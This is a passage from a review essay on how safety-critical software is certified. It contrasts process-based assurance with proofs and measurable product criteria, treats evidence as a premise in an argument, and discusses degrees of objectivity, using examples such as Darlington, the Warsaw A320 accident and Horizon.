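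The study is weaker evidence against process than it looks, because the developers in both groups had done nearly the same work. Rushby, in *FM and Argument-based Safety Cases*, counts 66 objectives for level A and 65 for level B, though the levels also differ in how much of the work independent people must check. The finding does cast doubt on the grading. Rushby associates level A with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ and level B with 10⁻⁷, and it is hard to see how one more objective could make software a hundred times more reliable. However, Habli and colleagues quote DO-178B's warning that a software level does not imply a failure rate.

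Process may also improve safety in ways that defect counts do not measure. The National Research Council thinks the excellent record of aircraft software is probably due largely to the industry's safety culture, and that much of DO-178B's benefit may come from encouraging that culture. If so, the rules make aircraft safer on the whole, but an assessor still cannot infer from compliance that a particular program is safe.

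The committee does give process evidence one essential role, preserving the link between the other evidence and the product. For example, process records can show that the software in service is the version the laboratory tested.

### The intern and the theorem prover

Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist at the University of Bielefeld, applied this reasoning to IEC 61508 in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (2011). He argues that nobody has reliably demonstrated a causal connection between development methods and software quality, which depends on how well people use the methods as well as which ones they choose. He wants the standard to require assessment of objective properties of the software that directly establish its fitness for purpose.

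His main example is "formal methods", which IEC 61508 recommends for the most critical software. The term covers hundreds of mathematical techniques for specifying, designing and checking programs. If a company writes its requirements and design in formal logic, then uses the theorem prover PVS to prove that the design meets every requirement, most people would agree that it has used formal methods. If the company gave this job to a summer intern who wanted to learn PVS and later used the results for course credit, it could still tick the box for "formal methods", but an assessor would be much less comfortable.

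The statement "formal methods were used" can be true even if the intern wrote the requirements down wrongly or misread what PVS had proved. It can also be true if the requirements were inadequate when she received them, if the product uses a different design from the one she checked, or if the tool that turned the design into code was faulty. It can be true even if somebody altered the processor's internal instructions.

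The intern's proof is as good as a professor's if it is correct and concerns the right requirements and the design in the actual product. Her qualifications matter mainly when the assessor cannot check those things.

The easiest improvement Ladkin proposes is to replace the label with a list of 26 specific tasks and products, such as a formal safety requirements specification or a proof that the source code fulfils the design. For each one, an assessor can ask whether the developer did it and has the result. He adds that a completed list would still not assure the software, because the developer must also have done the right tasks and done them well.

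### From requirements to object code

Engineers write requirements, then a design, then source code, which a compiler translates into object code, the bytes that the processor executes. There is usually no direct way to compare object code with requirements, so Ladkin's larger proposal is that the developer compare each form of the software with the one before it. The factory press from the first section can illustrate his five proposals, A to E. One requirement for the press is that it abort if the operator releases the controls before the point of no return.

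Proposal A calls for a rigorous and unambiguous requirements specification. If the press has two buttons, "releases the controls" could mean letting go of one or of both. The engineers also have to decide whether a signal that drops out for two milliseconds counts as a release. The developer must then check the specification for consistency, because another department may have asked that the press never stop halfway, and no program could meet that requirement and also stop the press whenever the controls are released.

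The developer must also check for what Ladkin calls relative completeness, which means that the requirements exclude all the dangerous behaviour that the specification's own language can express. If the specification distinguishes five phases of the press's movement and three states of the buttons (both held, one held, neither held), there are fifteen combinations, and an assessor can verify that the engineers have decided what should happen in each. Ladkin would like the specification to be as public as possible, so that users and neighbours could check it too.

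Proposal B requires a rigorous design and a formal demonstration that the design fulfils the requirements. For the press, this would be a proof that every release before the point of no return leads the state machine to abort. The assessor can check the proof with a program and confirm that the theorem matches the requirement. If there is no separate design document, the code has to serve as the design, which makes the demonstration much harder.

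Under proposal C, the developer declares which form of the program counts as the source code and demonstrates that it fulfils the design. If engineers draw a state machine and a tool turns it into C, the developer may declare either one the source code, but must account for the translation between them. Proposal D requires a demonstration that the object code fulfils the source code, since compilers have faults too. The assessor could look for a proof that the compiler is correct, or for a comparison of this particular object code with the source code. The assessor could also check that the bytes in the press's controller are the ones the developer examined.

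Proposal E covers run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or storing a number too large for its allotted space. These can stop a program or corrupt its data even when its logic is right. If the press's position counter overflowed, the controller might record that the press had not yet reached the point of no return when it had already passed it. Developers can use a language such as SPARK, which allows tools to rule out whole classes of such errors, or write the program to catch and handle them. The assessor can examine the tool's report or the handling code. Ladkin considers these techniques mature enough for the standard to require them.

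If all the demonstrations succeed, they show that the object code fulfils the source code, which fulfils the design, which fulfils the requirements. An assessor could check much of this by machine, and a second assessor should get the same result. This chain covers most of the ways the intern's work might have gone wrong, but it ends at the object code, so it doesn't cover the altered processor.

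Ladkin has no comparable proposal for testing. Statistical testing cannot practically demonstrate the reliability that critical software needs, yet he is sure that ordinary testing helps. He recalls writing a program in the 1980s that calculated with time intervals, and testing its functions with sanity checks and boundary cases as he went. A colleague who had never seen the code integrated the system in two hours and found one boundary case that Ladkin had missed. Ladkin heard of no further errors. But he cannot say precisely what assurance such tests provide, so he cannot write them into a standard as evidence.

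### Measurable acceptance criteria

Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010), of McMaster University in Canada, reach a similar view in *On Software Certification* by comparing software with ordinary products. One example is the baby walker, a wheeled frame that holds up an infant who is learning to walk. An American standard specifies stability tests with measurable results. In one, a tester stops the walker against an obstacle and records the force needed to tip it over. In another, the tester simulates a child leaning out and measures the turning force that tips the walker. A regulator deciding whether to approve the walker will run the tests independently and is very unlikely to inspect the manufacturer's development process.

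Some researchers find it strange that a baby walker has to pass tests designed for baby walkers, while regulators judge a pacemaker's software against general standards for software development. They compare judging software this way to trying someone for murder on circumstantial evidence alone. They argue that certification should measure agreed attributes of the product and combine the results by an agreed rule.

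Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues (2010), in *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases*, use building codes as their model. A Canadian code for concrete structures requires a compressive strength of at least 20 megapascals after 28 days. A laboratory can measure this by crushing a sample, and anyone with the right equipment can repeat the test. The code also prescribes how engineers calculate certain forces, and it is based on theory that experiments have confirmed.

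They therefore criticise safety cases, although they like them as a way to structure an argument. When every developer submits a different argument with different evidence, regulators see few comparable cases and have little chance to build expertise. Regulators also lack a repeatable way to decide whether an argument is sound. The National Research Council's committee, by contrast, wants developers to be free to choose their own methods and arguments, because fixed rules fall behind the technology. Both groups want evidence about the product, but they disagree about who should decide what that evidence is.

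The McMaster proposal is difficult to apply because, as Wassyng and his co-authors admit, there are no agreed measurements from which to calculate how dependable a program is. Concrete also behaves continuously, so a beam that carries 10 tonnes and 12 tonnes will carry 11, whereas a program that handles the inputs 10 and 12 correctly may fail on 11. Wassyng and his co-authors think this is partly why regulators turned to process, which is much easier to evaluate. Wassyng later worked on safety arguments himself. In *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System*, he, Gao, Karpati and colleagues see several advantages in structured arguments over free text.

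The best example of such evidence comes from the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario, the first in Canada to rely on software to shut down a reactor. In 1988 the regulators were unsure whether to license it, and the computer scientist David Parnas advised them to require proofs that the software was correct, alongside other checks. The proofs for the two shutdown systems filled more than twenty large binders. The regulators granted the licence after a guided walkthrough of each system, but ordered a complete redesign to make the software easier to maintain.

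For the redesign, the owner asked the regulator to comment in advance on the planned deliverables. Engineers wrote the requirements as tables, which nuclear specialists could read and software tools could translate for PVS. The regulator reviewed the major documents, then chose a slice through the system for a walkthrough. Wassyng and colleagues report that licensing went remarkably smoothly compared with the first time.

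Darlington's designers had made the proofs feasible by keeping the shutdown software separate from the software that ran the reactor. *Positioning Verification in the Context of Software/System Certification* (Bender, Maibaum and colleagues, 2011) puts the shutdown system at tens of thousands of lines of code and the control system at around half a million. Only the shutdown system had to meet the highest standard. In 2007 the National Research Council found that formal methods had proved effective only for small and medium-sized critical systems.

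### What a proof leaves out

A proof can show that code meets its specification, but the specification may be unsafe. The National Research Council explains the gap by giving two common words special meanings. A requirement describes an effect in the world, such as a patient receiving the right dose of radiation. A specification describes what the software does at its boundary, such as sending a certain signal to the machine that produces the beam. A dependability case therefore needs two arguments:

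- The program, as written, guarantees the specification.
- The specification, together with assumptions about the world, guarantees the requirement.

The argument from program to specification can in principle be entirely formal, so a machine can check it. The argument from specification to requirement usually cannot be entirely formal, because it depends on assumptions about the world that somebody has to investigate. For the radiation machine, these include that the patient lies still and that staff have put the right patient on the bed.

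The committee illustrates the danger with an accident at Warsaw airport in September 1993. The requirement was that an Airbus A320 could not use reverse thrust (redirecting the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft) while in the air. The specification was to disable reverse thrust unless both the left and right landing gear were compressed. This assumed that an aircraft without both sides compressed must still be flying. One A320 landed in strong wind and slid on a film of water for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available. It ran off the end of the runway into an embankment, killing a pilot and injuring dozens of people. The software had met its specification, so it could have passed Ladkin's proposals B to E.

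Such cases seem typical. The committee attributes only a tiny proportion of software failures to coding errors, and by far the largest group to mistakes in gathering, recording and analysing requirements. Security is a partial exception, since most reported vulnerabilities are in the code. If the committee is right, proof provides its strongest evidence about a relatively small part of the problem.

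In 2010 the computer scientist Zhong Shao proposed certifying software separately from the hardware, the operators and the physical world, with a formal proof as the certificate. Bender and colleagues reject this because an assessor must evaluate the specification too. A proof can show that the code meets the specification, but not that the specification is reasonable, and if the assessor changes the specification, someone has to redo the proof. A proof also relies on a model of the machine that runs the program. The National Research Council therefore wants extensive tests even of software that has been proved correct. In radiotherapy, for example, a technician would measure the beam to confirm that the dose matches the one entered at the workstation.

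Measurable criteria have the same limitation. The tipping tests for baby walkers could not have shown whether a child could roll down a flight of stairs, and the standard later added tests with moving walkers. Canada then banned baby walkers, having concluded that even a good product standard might not make them safe.

### The defenders' reply

Apart from Shao, the people who demand product evidence mostly accept these limits, but they argue that the limits don't justify settling for weaker evidence about what a proof can establish. An assessor who has a sound proof for every step from requirements to object code can spend their time on the requirements and the assumptions about the world, where most of the danger lies.

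They also think engineers can find more of the missing hazards than critics suppose. Ladkin's check for relative completeness requires engineers to make a decision about every danger that the specification can express, but it misses dangers outside the specification's vocabulary. In his example, the hinge grease on a stable door gives off poisonous fumes, but the specification has terms only for horses and doors, so he leaves that hazard to be discovered later. The McMaster researchers would rely on standards for particular products, which committees can update after each unpleasant surprise, as they did with the walkers. This approach works better for products with a long history than for new ones.

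The National Research Council recommends writing down the remaining assumptions and having specialists confirm them, with tests under operating conditions where necessary. It suggests that if the Warsaw aircraft's developers had stated the requirement in terms of being airborne, they might have noticed that their assumption about the landing gear was false. This is plausible, though it benefits from hindsight. If a developer cannot produce adequate evidence at a reasonable cost, the committee recommends simplifying the system or lowering expectations, and accepts that some systems may be impossible to build to the required standard.

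Thomas is stricter and would start every safety case from the position that only an independently reviewed proof or statistically valid testing is acceptable evidence that a system meets a safety requirement. Developers could depart from this only if they did so openly, with the agreement of the main parties, and decided in advance who would be liable for an accident. Thomas later added that the customer or regulator should see any gap between the evidence needed and the evidence available. He suspects that much of the industry resists because its livelihood depends on claims it cannot support.

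The proposal to certify products by proof and measurement, instead of certifying the process, also needs evidence. The National Research Council complains of a pervasive lack of data on software failures, development methods and the benefits of certification. This lack of data also makes it hard to show that the proposed change would prevent more accidents. Habli, Hawkins and Alexander (2021), in *Safety Cases*, observe that supporters of safety cases, too, have justified them by theory and by plausible, common-sense arguments. Ladkin's case is stronger because it is mostly logical. A proof about the object code bears directly on what the press will do, whereas a record that somebody used formal methods does not.

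Even so, the demand that developers show every claim to be true goes further than its supporters' own account of evidence allows. Developers can show that a program meets its specification, but concluding that it is safe depends on assumptions that experts have to confirm. An assessor with a complete set of proofs for the A320's software would still have needed to ask someone how an airliner touches down on a wet runway in a strong wind. This is one reason the committee lists expertise alongside evidence. John Rushby, another committee member, writes in *Safety Cases for Certification* that certification is "ultimately a judgement".

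## The view that evidence is only a premise in an argument

At Warsaw, a belief about landing gear linked what engineers could prove about the software to what they wanted to conclude about the aircraft. In *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023) argue that appeals to evidence generally depend on beliefs like this one. The researchers, from the University of Glasgow, NASA and the aircraft maker Joby Aviation, hold that nothing is evidence by itself. They say that calling something evidence is short for giving an argument in which that thing is one premise and the conclusion is some claim, often unstated.

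### The rock and the broken window

The main example for this view is a rock lying on the floor beyond a broken window. Someone who wants to know how the window broke may take the rock as evidence that a rock broke it, while someone who wants to know what scratched the floor may take it as evidence that a rock made the scratch. The rock is therefore evidence only in relation to a claim, not in itself. "X is evidence" is an incomplete statement until the speaker adds which claim, Y, it supports.

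If X is evidence for Y, then Y must be a claim that can be true or false, because evidence makes a claim more likely to be true. X must be a statement too, because premises are statements. McCardel and colleagues therefore replace the rock with the statement "There is a rock on the floor beyond the broken window." *Elaborating the Concept of Evidence in Safety Cases* (Sun and Kelly, 2012) had already proposed something similar, "evidence assertions", which are the minimal statements that someone can draw from the source data. A solution in Goal Structuring Notation, such as "Fault tree for hazard H1", is not a statement of this kind. Under McCardel and colleagues' proposal, the safety case's author would have to write down what the fault tree shows, for example that every cut set contains a component failure, and a reader could then disagree with it.

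Two people can agree that the rock is on the floor and still disagree about whether it is evidence, because one of them thinks it was lying there before the window broke. The method for exposing such beliefs has four steps:

1. State X as a proposition.
2. State Y as a proposition.
3. Imagine a smart and generally well-informed opponent who accepts X but denies Y. Work out what else the opponent might believe that would justify this position, and add as premises the author's own beliefs that contradict it.
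4. Put the statements together and choose a qualifier, such as "likely", that matches the support they give to Y.

For the window, the opponent might think that the rock was there all along, or that some other object did the damage. An author who disagrees on both points ends up with this argument:

- X: A rock is lying on the floor beyond the broken window.
- B1: Before the window broke, the rock was somewhere else.
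- B2: No other object near the window would have broken it if somebody had thrown it.
- Therefore, likely, Y: A rock broke the window.

Imagining an opponent keeps the list short, because it can leave out anything the opponent would accept, such as the fact that rocks can break windows. But the list depends on which objections the designer can imagine, and McCardel and colleagues call their method a rough guide. A designer who had never thought of an airliner sliding on a film of water would probably not have imagined an opponent who had. Real opponents, such as an independent assessor, can help. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, builds the whole argument out of such challenges. He lists "defeaters", which are specific doubts about a claim or a statement of evidence, and argues that confidence grows as engineers eliminate them.

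### A passed safety test

The same steps work on the 500 tests of the factory press. X is the statement that the press never closed when it should not have in 500 logged tests. Y is the claim that it can close unintentionally only because a component has failed. An opponent could accept the log and still deny Y, perhaps because the factory has since installed new software, because the sensors would have missed a brief movement, or because the fault needs a sequence of inputs that nobody tried. To answer these doubts, the author has to add three premises:

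- B1: The press in the factory runs the software version that the testers used.
- B2: The test equipment would have recorded any unintended closing.
- B3: If the logic contained a fault that could close the press, at least one of the 500 tests would have triggered it.

An assessor can check B1 by comparing version numbers, and B2 by deliberately closing the press and checking the log. B3 is much harder to check, and it now contains most of the original question. The author can try to support B3 with an analysis of the controller's states, or weaken the claim. McCardel and colleagues find that people commonly weaken Y once they see which premises they can defend. Here, the author might weaken Y to the claim that the press does not close unintentionally in response to the kinds of input tested. That is easier to defend, but the operators also need to know about all the other inputs.

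They also suggest asking how well Y would explain X. Fault-free logic would explain 500 clean results very well, but so would a fault that none of the tests triggered.

The log is stronger evidence if Y is instead the narrower claim that the testers carried out the tests in their plan, which is the sort of thing a quality auditor checks. An opponent who accepts the log then has almost no grounds for disputing Y.

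### The missing premise in software certification

In one of the paper's examples, X is that assessors judged a piece of software to meet the level B objectives of DO-178C, the successor to the DO-178B guidelines for aircraft software. Y is that the software satisfies the system requirements that the aircraft's designers allocated to it.

An opponent has several ways to accept X and deny Y. The audit may have been careless. Even a careful audit can miss something, since no assessor has time to go back over every part of every document. The objectives themselves may be flawed, or may suit ordinary programs but not neural networks. McCardel and colleagues respond with three premises, and conclude that Y is "very likely":

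- B1: Qualified people assessed the software's conformance to DO-178C.
- B2: An assessment by qualified people is enough to show that the software meets the objectives.
- B3: Meeting the objectives ensures that this software is of adequate quality.

B3 is the most important premise, and the support for it is indirect. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, accept that aviation software has a good safety record but observe that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software "work", or even what that means. As the National Research Council suspected, the record might owe as much to the industry's safety culture as to the standards.

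In his lecture slides *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain*, Holloway (2015) complains that current practice emphasises producing data but leaves mostly implicit why the data are sufficient (the warrant, in Toulmin's layout). This makes it hard to know which items of data matter most, or which ones a developer could drop without making the software worse. In a project funded by NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, he tried to write out the argument that DO-178C leaves unstated.

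### Why they distrust the word

McCardel and colleagues want safety engineers to keep the concept of evidence but avoid the word when a lot is at stake. Someone who says "X is evidence of Y" usually implies that X is true. The speaker also endorses the inference from X to Y and suggests that Y is true or at least probable. A speaker who believed otherwise would say "misleading evidence" or add some other warning. Someone who uses the word therefore approves both the fact and the inference before anyone has examined either.

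Suppose an engineer tells a meeting, "We have evidence that the press is safe." Her colleagues may well move on to the next item. If she instead reports the same work as 500 tests in which the press did not close unintentionally, somebody is more likely to ask how she chose the tests.

They also advise against turning such arguments into deductive ones, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion. This is easy to do for the window by adding a premise, C, which states that if X, B1 and B2 are all true, then a rock broke the window. The argument is now valid, but C is too strong, because somebody might have put the rock on the floor after the window broke and carried away the object that really broke it. Adding C amounts to assuming that there are no such counterexamples, which an opponent has no reason to grant. Keeping the word "likely" lets even a reader without specialist knowledge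 see that the premises don't guarantee the conclusion.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer deductive steps. In their later report on confidence (2022), they require a strong positive argument and examine objections and residual doubts separately. An overstated premise such as C is useful in this approach because an assessor can identify and reject it, whereas it is hard to say what would refute a claim qualified by "likely".

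The DO-178C example gives them some support. Its premise B3 is nearly as strong as C. Anyone who accepts that the software meets the objectives, and that meeting them ensures adequate quality, has very little reason left to doubt C. The words "very likely" therefore add almost nothing, and the serious doubt is about B3 itself.

Long arguments cause another problem for qualifiers. If a safety case depends on ten successive steps that fail independently, and each is 95% reliable, the whole chain is only about 60% reliable. McCardel and colleagues distrust precise figures for the strength of evidence, but doubt accumulates with each step even when no one puts a figure on it.

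Holloway and Wasson (2021), in *A Primer on Argument Assessment*, tell the assessor to judge each step assuming its premises are true, then confirm that every step passed. A long argument could pass this check even if its top claim were much less certain than any single step. To prevent this, the assessor would have to demand more of each step in longer arguments.

### Where an assessor may stop

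If evidence is only a premise, an assessor can always ask for an argument in support of it. Graydon and Holloway (2015) ran into this problem in *"Evidence" Under a Magnifying Glass*, when they looked at how the safety literature uses the word "evidence". Few of the main works define it, but in their examples it seems to cover processes for finding things out, the resulting information, and the relevant documents. For the press, a developer might cite the testing, but an assessor might doubt it because the procedure was poor. The developer might instead cite the finding of no unintended closings, which the assessor might doubt because somebody misread the data, or the test report, which the assessor might doubt because it is an old draft.

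They also found that further argument could replace any item of evidence. Instead of citing the test report, the developer could argue that the testers were competent and their sensors accurate. The developer could then support the claim about the sensors with a calibration certificate, or replace the certificate with an argument about the laboratory that issued it. General models of informal argument give no clear guidance on when to stop arguing and cite evidence.

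*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* proposes that developers move the reasons for trusting an item of evidence into a separate confidence argument, but that argument must also end at premises accepted without further argument.

Holloway and Wasson propose that every line of argument must end in premises that its audience already believes. They accept four kinds of final premise:

- Practically everyone accepts it, as with a simple fact of arithmetic.
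- Specialists in the field accept it, for example that compilers are not free of errors.
- It cites a document or other item that specialists accept as enough to establish it.
- It is an assumption, labelled as such, that all the stakeholders accept, for example that nobody will use the device underwater.

A premise can also rest on another argument, or on one that the developer has promised to supply, but then the assessor has to examine that argument too. Holloway and Wasson think it is feasible to write objective general criteria for whether a premise is believable, but not for whether it is relevant to the conclusion, because relevance depends too much on the field and the circumstances.

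All four stopping places depend on what people accept, and people can accept something false. Before the accident at Warsaw, specialists might well have accepted that an aircraft was still in the air unless both sides of its landing gear were compressed. Holloway and Wasson acknowledge that aviation is full of cases in which an accident made previously acceptable reasoning unacceptable, and that assessors can rely only on current knowledge.

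### How courts stop

Courts face the same problem and have limited time to decide, so they use rules. In the United States, Rule 104(b) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* covers background premises. When the relevance of an item depends on some further fact, someone must introduce enough proof to support a finding that the fact exists. If the rock matters only because it was somewhere else before the window broke, the party relying on it must offer proof that it was somewhere else.

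Other facts need no proof. Under Rule 201, a court can take "judicial notice" of a fact that nobody could reasonably dispute. A civil jury must then treat the fact as conclusive, but a criminal jury may reject it.

The amount of proof required also depends on the stakes. Holloway and Wasson give the example of Jeremiah, who has to pick a whole number from 1 to 20. If nothing is known about his habits, the claim that he picked a number below 12 has 11 chances in 20 of being right. That would satisfy the civil standard of "more likely than not" but fall far short of "beyond a reasonable doubt".

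A badly chosen stopping place can do great harm. From 1984, English law admitted a computer's records only if someone showed that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the records. According to the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the law replaced this requirement in 2000 with a presumption that the computer was working correctly. A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the other side must then prove that it was not.

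Hundreds of people who ran local post offices were wrongly convicted based on data from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software. As in the example of the rock and the window, the argument went from X, that Horizon showed money missing, to Y, that the defendant had taken it. It also needed the background premise that Horizon was working correctly. This was the legal presumption, and defendants had to disprove it.

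The presumption was still in force in March 2026, when the House of Lords debated it. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Baroness Kidron asking how people could contest such evidence without proper access to the system that produced it. An assessor would face the same difficulty if she had to accept a developer's test results unless she could find a fault in test equipment she was not allowed to examine.

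Courts sometimes treat machine records as a separate category of evidence. *The witness you may not need* (2026) reports a South African case in which prosecutors relied on mobile phone records without calling a witness from the phone company to authenticate them. The High Court confirmed that such records may count as "real" evidence rather than hearsay, depending on how they were created. The court then avoids an argument about a witness's credibility, but someone still has to decide whether the machine is reliable.

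### What the demand for objective evidence still excludes

If evidence is only a premise, the demand that it be objective might seem to exclude nothing. Suppose the chief engineer for the press signs and dates a note that reads, "In my judgement the press is safe." The note is objective evidence if that means a verifiable record. It is weak evidence because the argument lacks the premise that her judgement about such presses is reliable, and an assessor discovers this by examining the argument. On this view, regulators should ask for good arguments and stop requiring evidence to be "objective", because the word only encourages developers to collect records.

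The best reply is that people can agree on a premise that nobody has checked. Under DO-178C, a developer's data should be unambiguous, verifiable and traceable, among other things. According to the definitions Holloway quotes, this means that the wording allows only one interpretation, a person or tool can check the information for correctness, and somebody can determine where it came from. A manager's remark that "the tests went fine" meets none of these criteria. Yet if all the stakeholders trusted the manager, they could agree to record the remark as an assumption, and Holloway and Wasson's stopping rule would accept it, whereas a requirement for objective evidence would exclude it.

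The demand for objective evidence therefore excludes some individual premises, but it cannot show that the remaining premises together support the conclusion. Holloway calls evidence "always necessary but never sufficient". Assessors could make the demand more useful by applying it to the background premises as well. For the press, the developer could support B1 with a record of the installed software version and B2 with a record of the check on the test equipment. No comparable record exists for B3, the premise that 500 tests would have exposed any dangerous fault, so the developer would have to say who judged the tests sufficient and why.

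## The view that objectivity comes in degrees

Some ways of deciding that 500 tests are enough deserve more trust than others. If the programmer who wrote the press's software also picked the tests, an assessor has less reason to rely on them than if an outside team had derived them from the controller's states by a published method. Neither choice is purely objective, but the outside team's is more objective than the programmer's. Researchers at DNV, a Norwegian classification society, have built an account of assurance around such comparisons. (Classification societies publish safety rules for ships, survey the ships and issue the certificates that owners need to operate them.)

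In *Building Confidence*, Haugen (2025) starts from the idea that assurance gives people justified confidence. To be justifiably confident in a system, people must know how it behaves, and the more dangerous it is, the stronger their knowledge has to be. An assessor therefore needs a way to tell strong knowledge from weak. Haugen proposes to measure the strength of knowledge by its degree of objectivity, because people are more likely to reach the truth if they enquire objectively.

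In an earlier paper, *The Importance of Assuring Algorithm-based Verification Agents*, he writes that even highly objective evidence does not reveal the ultimate truth about a system. So when he calls evidence "objective", he does not mean that it settles whether a claim is true.

### Douglas's three categories

Haugen takes his categories from the philosopher Heather Douglas. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, Douglas (2013) observes that people who call a result objective are partly urging others to trust it. She identifies eight meanings of the word that somebody could check in practice, all of which are matters of degree. She groups them by what a person would have to examine: how people interact with the world, how an individual reasons, or how a group reaches agreement.

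Haugen's first category covers how people produce "artefacts", which include source code, test results and inspection reports. An assessor would ask whether the method suited the question, and whether skilled people applied it with reliable tools. According to Douglas, a result also becomes more objective when several independent methods lead to it. An infrared scan that roughly agrees with a thermometer adds new evidence, whereas converting the thermometer's reading from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not. For the factory press, the fault tree and the hazard-directed tests are different methods, so agreement between them adds some objectivity. It adds less if both teams worked from the same list of hazards, because both would miss any hazard not on it.

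The category of reasoning concerns how people think about the artefacts. An assessor would look at who drew the conclusions, what they stood to gain and how independent they were of the developer. DNV's *Statement of Impartiality* links the company's objectivity to avoiding conflicts of interest. According to Douglas, people reason badly when they let a wish take the place of evidence, but they need values to decide which errors are more serious. An engineer uses values properly when asking for extra tests because the press could crush a hand, but not when ignoring a failed test because delivery is due on Friday.

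Independence is harder to judge when software does the checking. Haugen considers an autonomous ferry that has to tell a canoe from a log, since it may run over the log. A program could generate thousands of test scenarios, but somebody has to tell it what is realistic. He suggests that a canoe will probably stay below about 11 knots, the average speed of the 200-metre world record, and then asks what the limit should be with more than one paddler. If the ferry's developer also wrote the test generator, both programs could contain the same wrong guess about canoes, and no test would expose it. Haugen compares such a tool to toy binoculars that show a built-in picture of bright skies wherever the user points them. He wants an independent organisation to build the tool, or at least to verify it.

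Haugen's third category is the social process by which people agree on methods and on what the results mean. He thinks agreement is stronger evidence when the experts have different but relevant skills. An assessor would ask who took part, whether they could object and how the group dealt with objections. Suppose a ship's officer, a sensor specialist and a programmer review the ferry's test scenarios. The officer may know how canoeists behave near a dock, and the sensor specialist may know how fog affects a camera. If they agree on the scenarios after trying to find fault with them, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among three programmers from the same office.

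Douglas distinguishes this kind of agreement, reached through argument, from two others. Observers may report the same thing without discussing it, or everyone may get the same answer because they follow a fixed procedure, as when teachers mark a multiple-choice exam.

Evidence could do well in all three categories and still be irrelevant to the claim. An independent team might test the press's klaxon 200 times, by an agreed method, and learn nothing about whether the press can close by itself. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, therefore separate "objective" from "strong". Both work at DNV, but they draw on a different philosopher, Inkeri Koskinen. They call an assurance case objective if its authors have done enough to guard against the risk of constructing or interpreting it improperly. A strong case must also have relevant evidence, and enough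 of it to justify confidence in the claim. Haugen deals with the problem of relevance partly in how he describes verification.

### Intensity and rigour

Haugen describes verification by its intensity and its rigour. Intensity covers how much of the system people examine, how many artefacts they look at and how involved they are in each phase of the system's life. Rigour covers how thoroughly they examine each thing and how little room they leave for contradictions in the results. He compares the effort to a mesh, where more intensity makes the openings smaller and more rigour means examining each opening more closely.

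Running 5,000 tests on the press instead of 500 would raise the intensity. Having a second engineer check every result, or replacing an informal review with a formal analysis, would raise the rigour. Each addresses different doubts. If the press has a fault that none of the 500 tests triggered, examining those tests more closely will not reveal it, but running more might. If the sensors miss brief movements, another 4,500 tests with the same sensors would add little. An assessor who hears that a developer has "doubled the verification effort" should ask whether intensity or rigour has increased.

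### The risk of deciding wrongly

Haugen also distinguishes system risk, the risk of harm from operating the system, from assurance risk, the risk of making a wrong decision about the system because one's knowledge is weak or inaccurate. An assessor may accept a false claim or reject a true one. Rejecting a safe autonomous ferry, for example, might leave passengers on an older boat that is more dangerous. In Haugen's view, people need stronger knowledge as the consequences of either mistake become more serious. They can get it by supporting the claim, or by trying hard and failing to show that it is false.

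The two risks can change separately. A new guard on the press lowers the system risk, even if nobody tells the assessor about it. A careful review of old test records lowers the assurance risk but doesn't change the press. Haugen blurs this distinction a little by counting uncertainty as part of system risk, so better knowledge reduces system risk too. But a press with a hidden fault is just as likely to injure someone after the review as before it, unless somebody finds the fault and acts on it.

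### Why Haugen rejects a checklist score

Even if objectivity comes in degrees, Haugen rules out measuring it by giving each category a mark and adding up the marks. He considers the categories too entangled to treat separately, and thinks the strength of knowledge emerges from a project as a whole. Suppose an assessor gave the press's evidence five out of five for its methods, zero for independence and five for expert agreement. Another press might score three, four and three, for the same total of ten. But the first press's lack of independence casts doubt on its other two marks, because the developer's staff chose the methods and all the experts who agreed were the developer's employees. Douglas's finding that none of her eight senses of objectivity can stand in for another also counts against adding up marks.

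Haugen would instead have experts in the relevant fields judge the evidence as a whole, with the categories as a guide. McGeorge and Glomsrud describe how this might work for the autonomous ferry. They first tried to write a single safety argument for its navigation, but it needed too many claims with too many connections between them, and some of the companies involved were unwilling to share their details. They therefore divided the case into modules, each supporting one guarantee that holds if certain assumptions are true. For example, the planning system guarantees a safe next position, assuming among other things that it receives data on every obstacle. An assessor asks whether the guarantee could fail even if all its assumptions were true. Whether the detection system supplies that data is a separate question.

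The assessor then judges how strong and objective each module is, and the developer does more work on the weak ones. McGeorge and Glomsrud prefer this to safety integrity levels, which prescribe how much rigour to apply based on past experience, because they think technology now changes too fast for that experience to be a reliable guide. They also decline to assign probabilities to claims because they know of no objective way to do so.

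An advantage of the score is that two assessors who fill in the same checklist should get the same total, which is one of Douglas's senses of objectivity. Experts who judge the evidence as a whole may disagree about how objective it is, and Haugen warns that what seems reasonable to people depends largely on what they already believe. His measure of objectivity is therefore less objective, in that one respect, than the checklist it replaces. One defence, drawn from Douglas's work, is that a fixed procedure only moves the judgement to whoever designed it, and can force people to ignore relevant evidence. That is a good reason to distrust the total, but a regulator comparing a hundred applications might still want the consistency.

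### When the experts agree and are wrong

Douglas accepts that a whole group can share an illusion, or overlook something because its members have the same values. A varied membership helps, but members need enough common ground to understand one another, and the more training they share, the more blind spots they are likely to share. Even a varied group can go wrong when nearly everyone in it believes the same thing.

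Agreement may also come from a coherent story. Haugen cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people feel confident when information fits together, whether or not it is true. Haugen writes that a safety case without sufficiently objective evidence is "just another coherent story".

He sees standards as a product of expert agreement, so their value depends on what the experts knew. McGeorge and Glomsrud recall the early steamboats, whose boilers exploded 233 times between 1816 and 1848, killing 2,562 people, according to reports of the time. Lawmakers held owners and captains responsible, but neither group knew how to prevent the explosions. Accidents fell sharply only after engineers worked out why boilers explode, almost a century after the first explosion, and wrote standards that used this knowledge. A committee could have agreed on a boiler standard in 1830, perhaps unanimously,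 but it would have had little knowledge to base the standard on.

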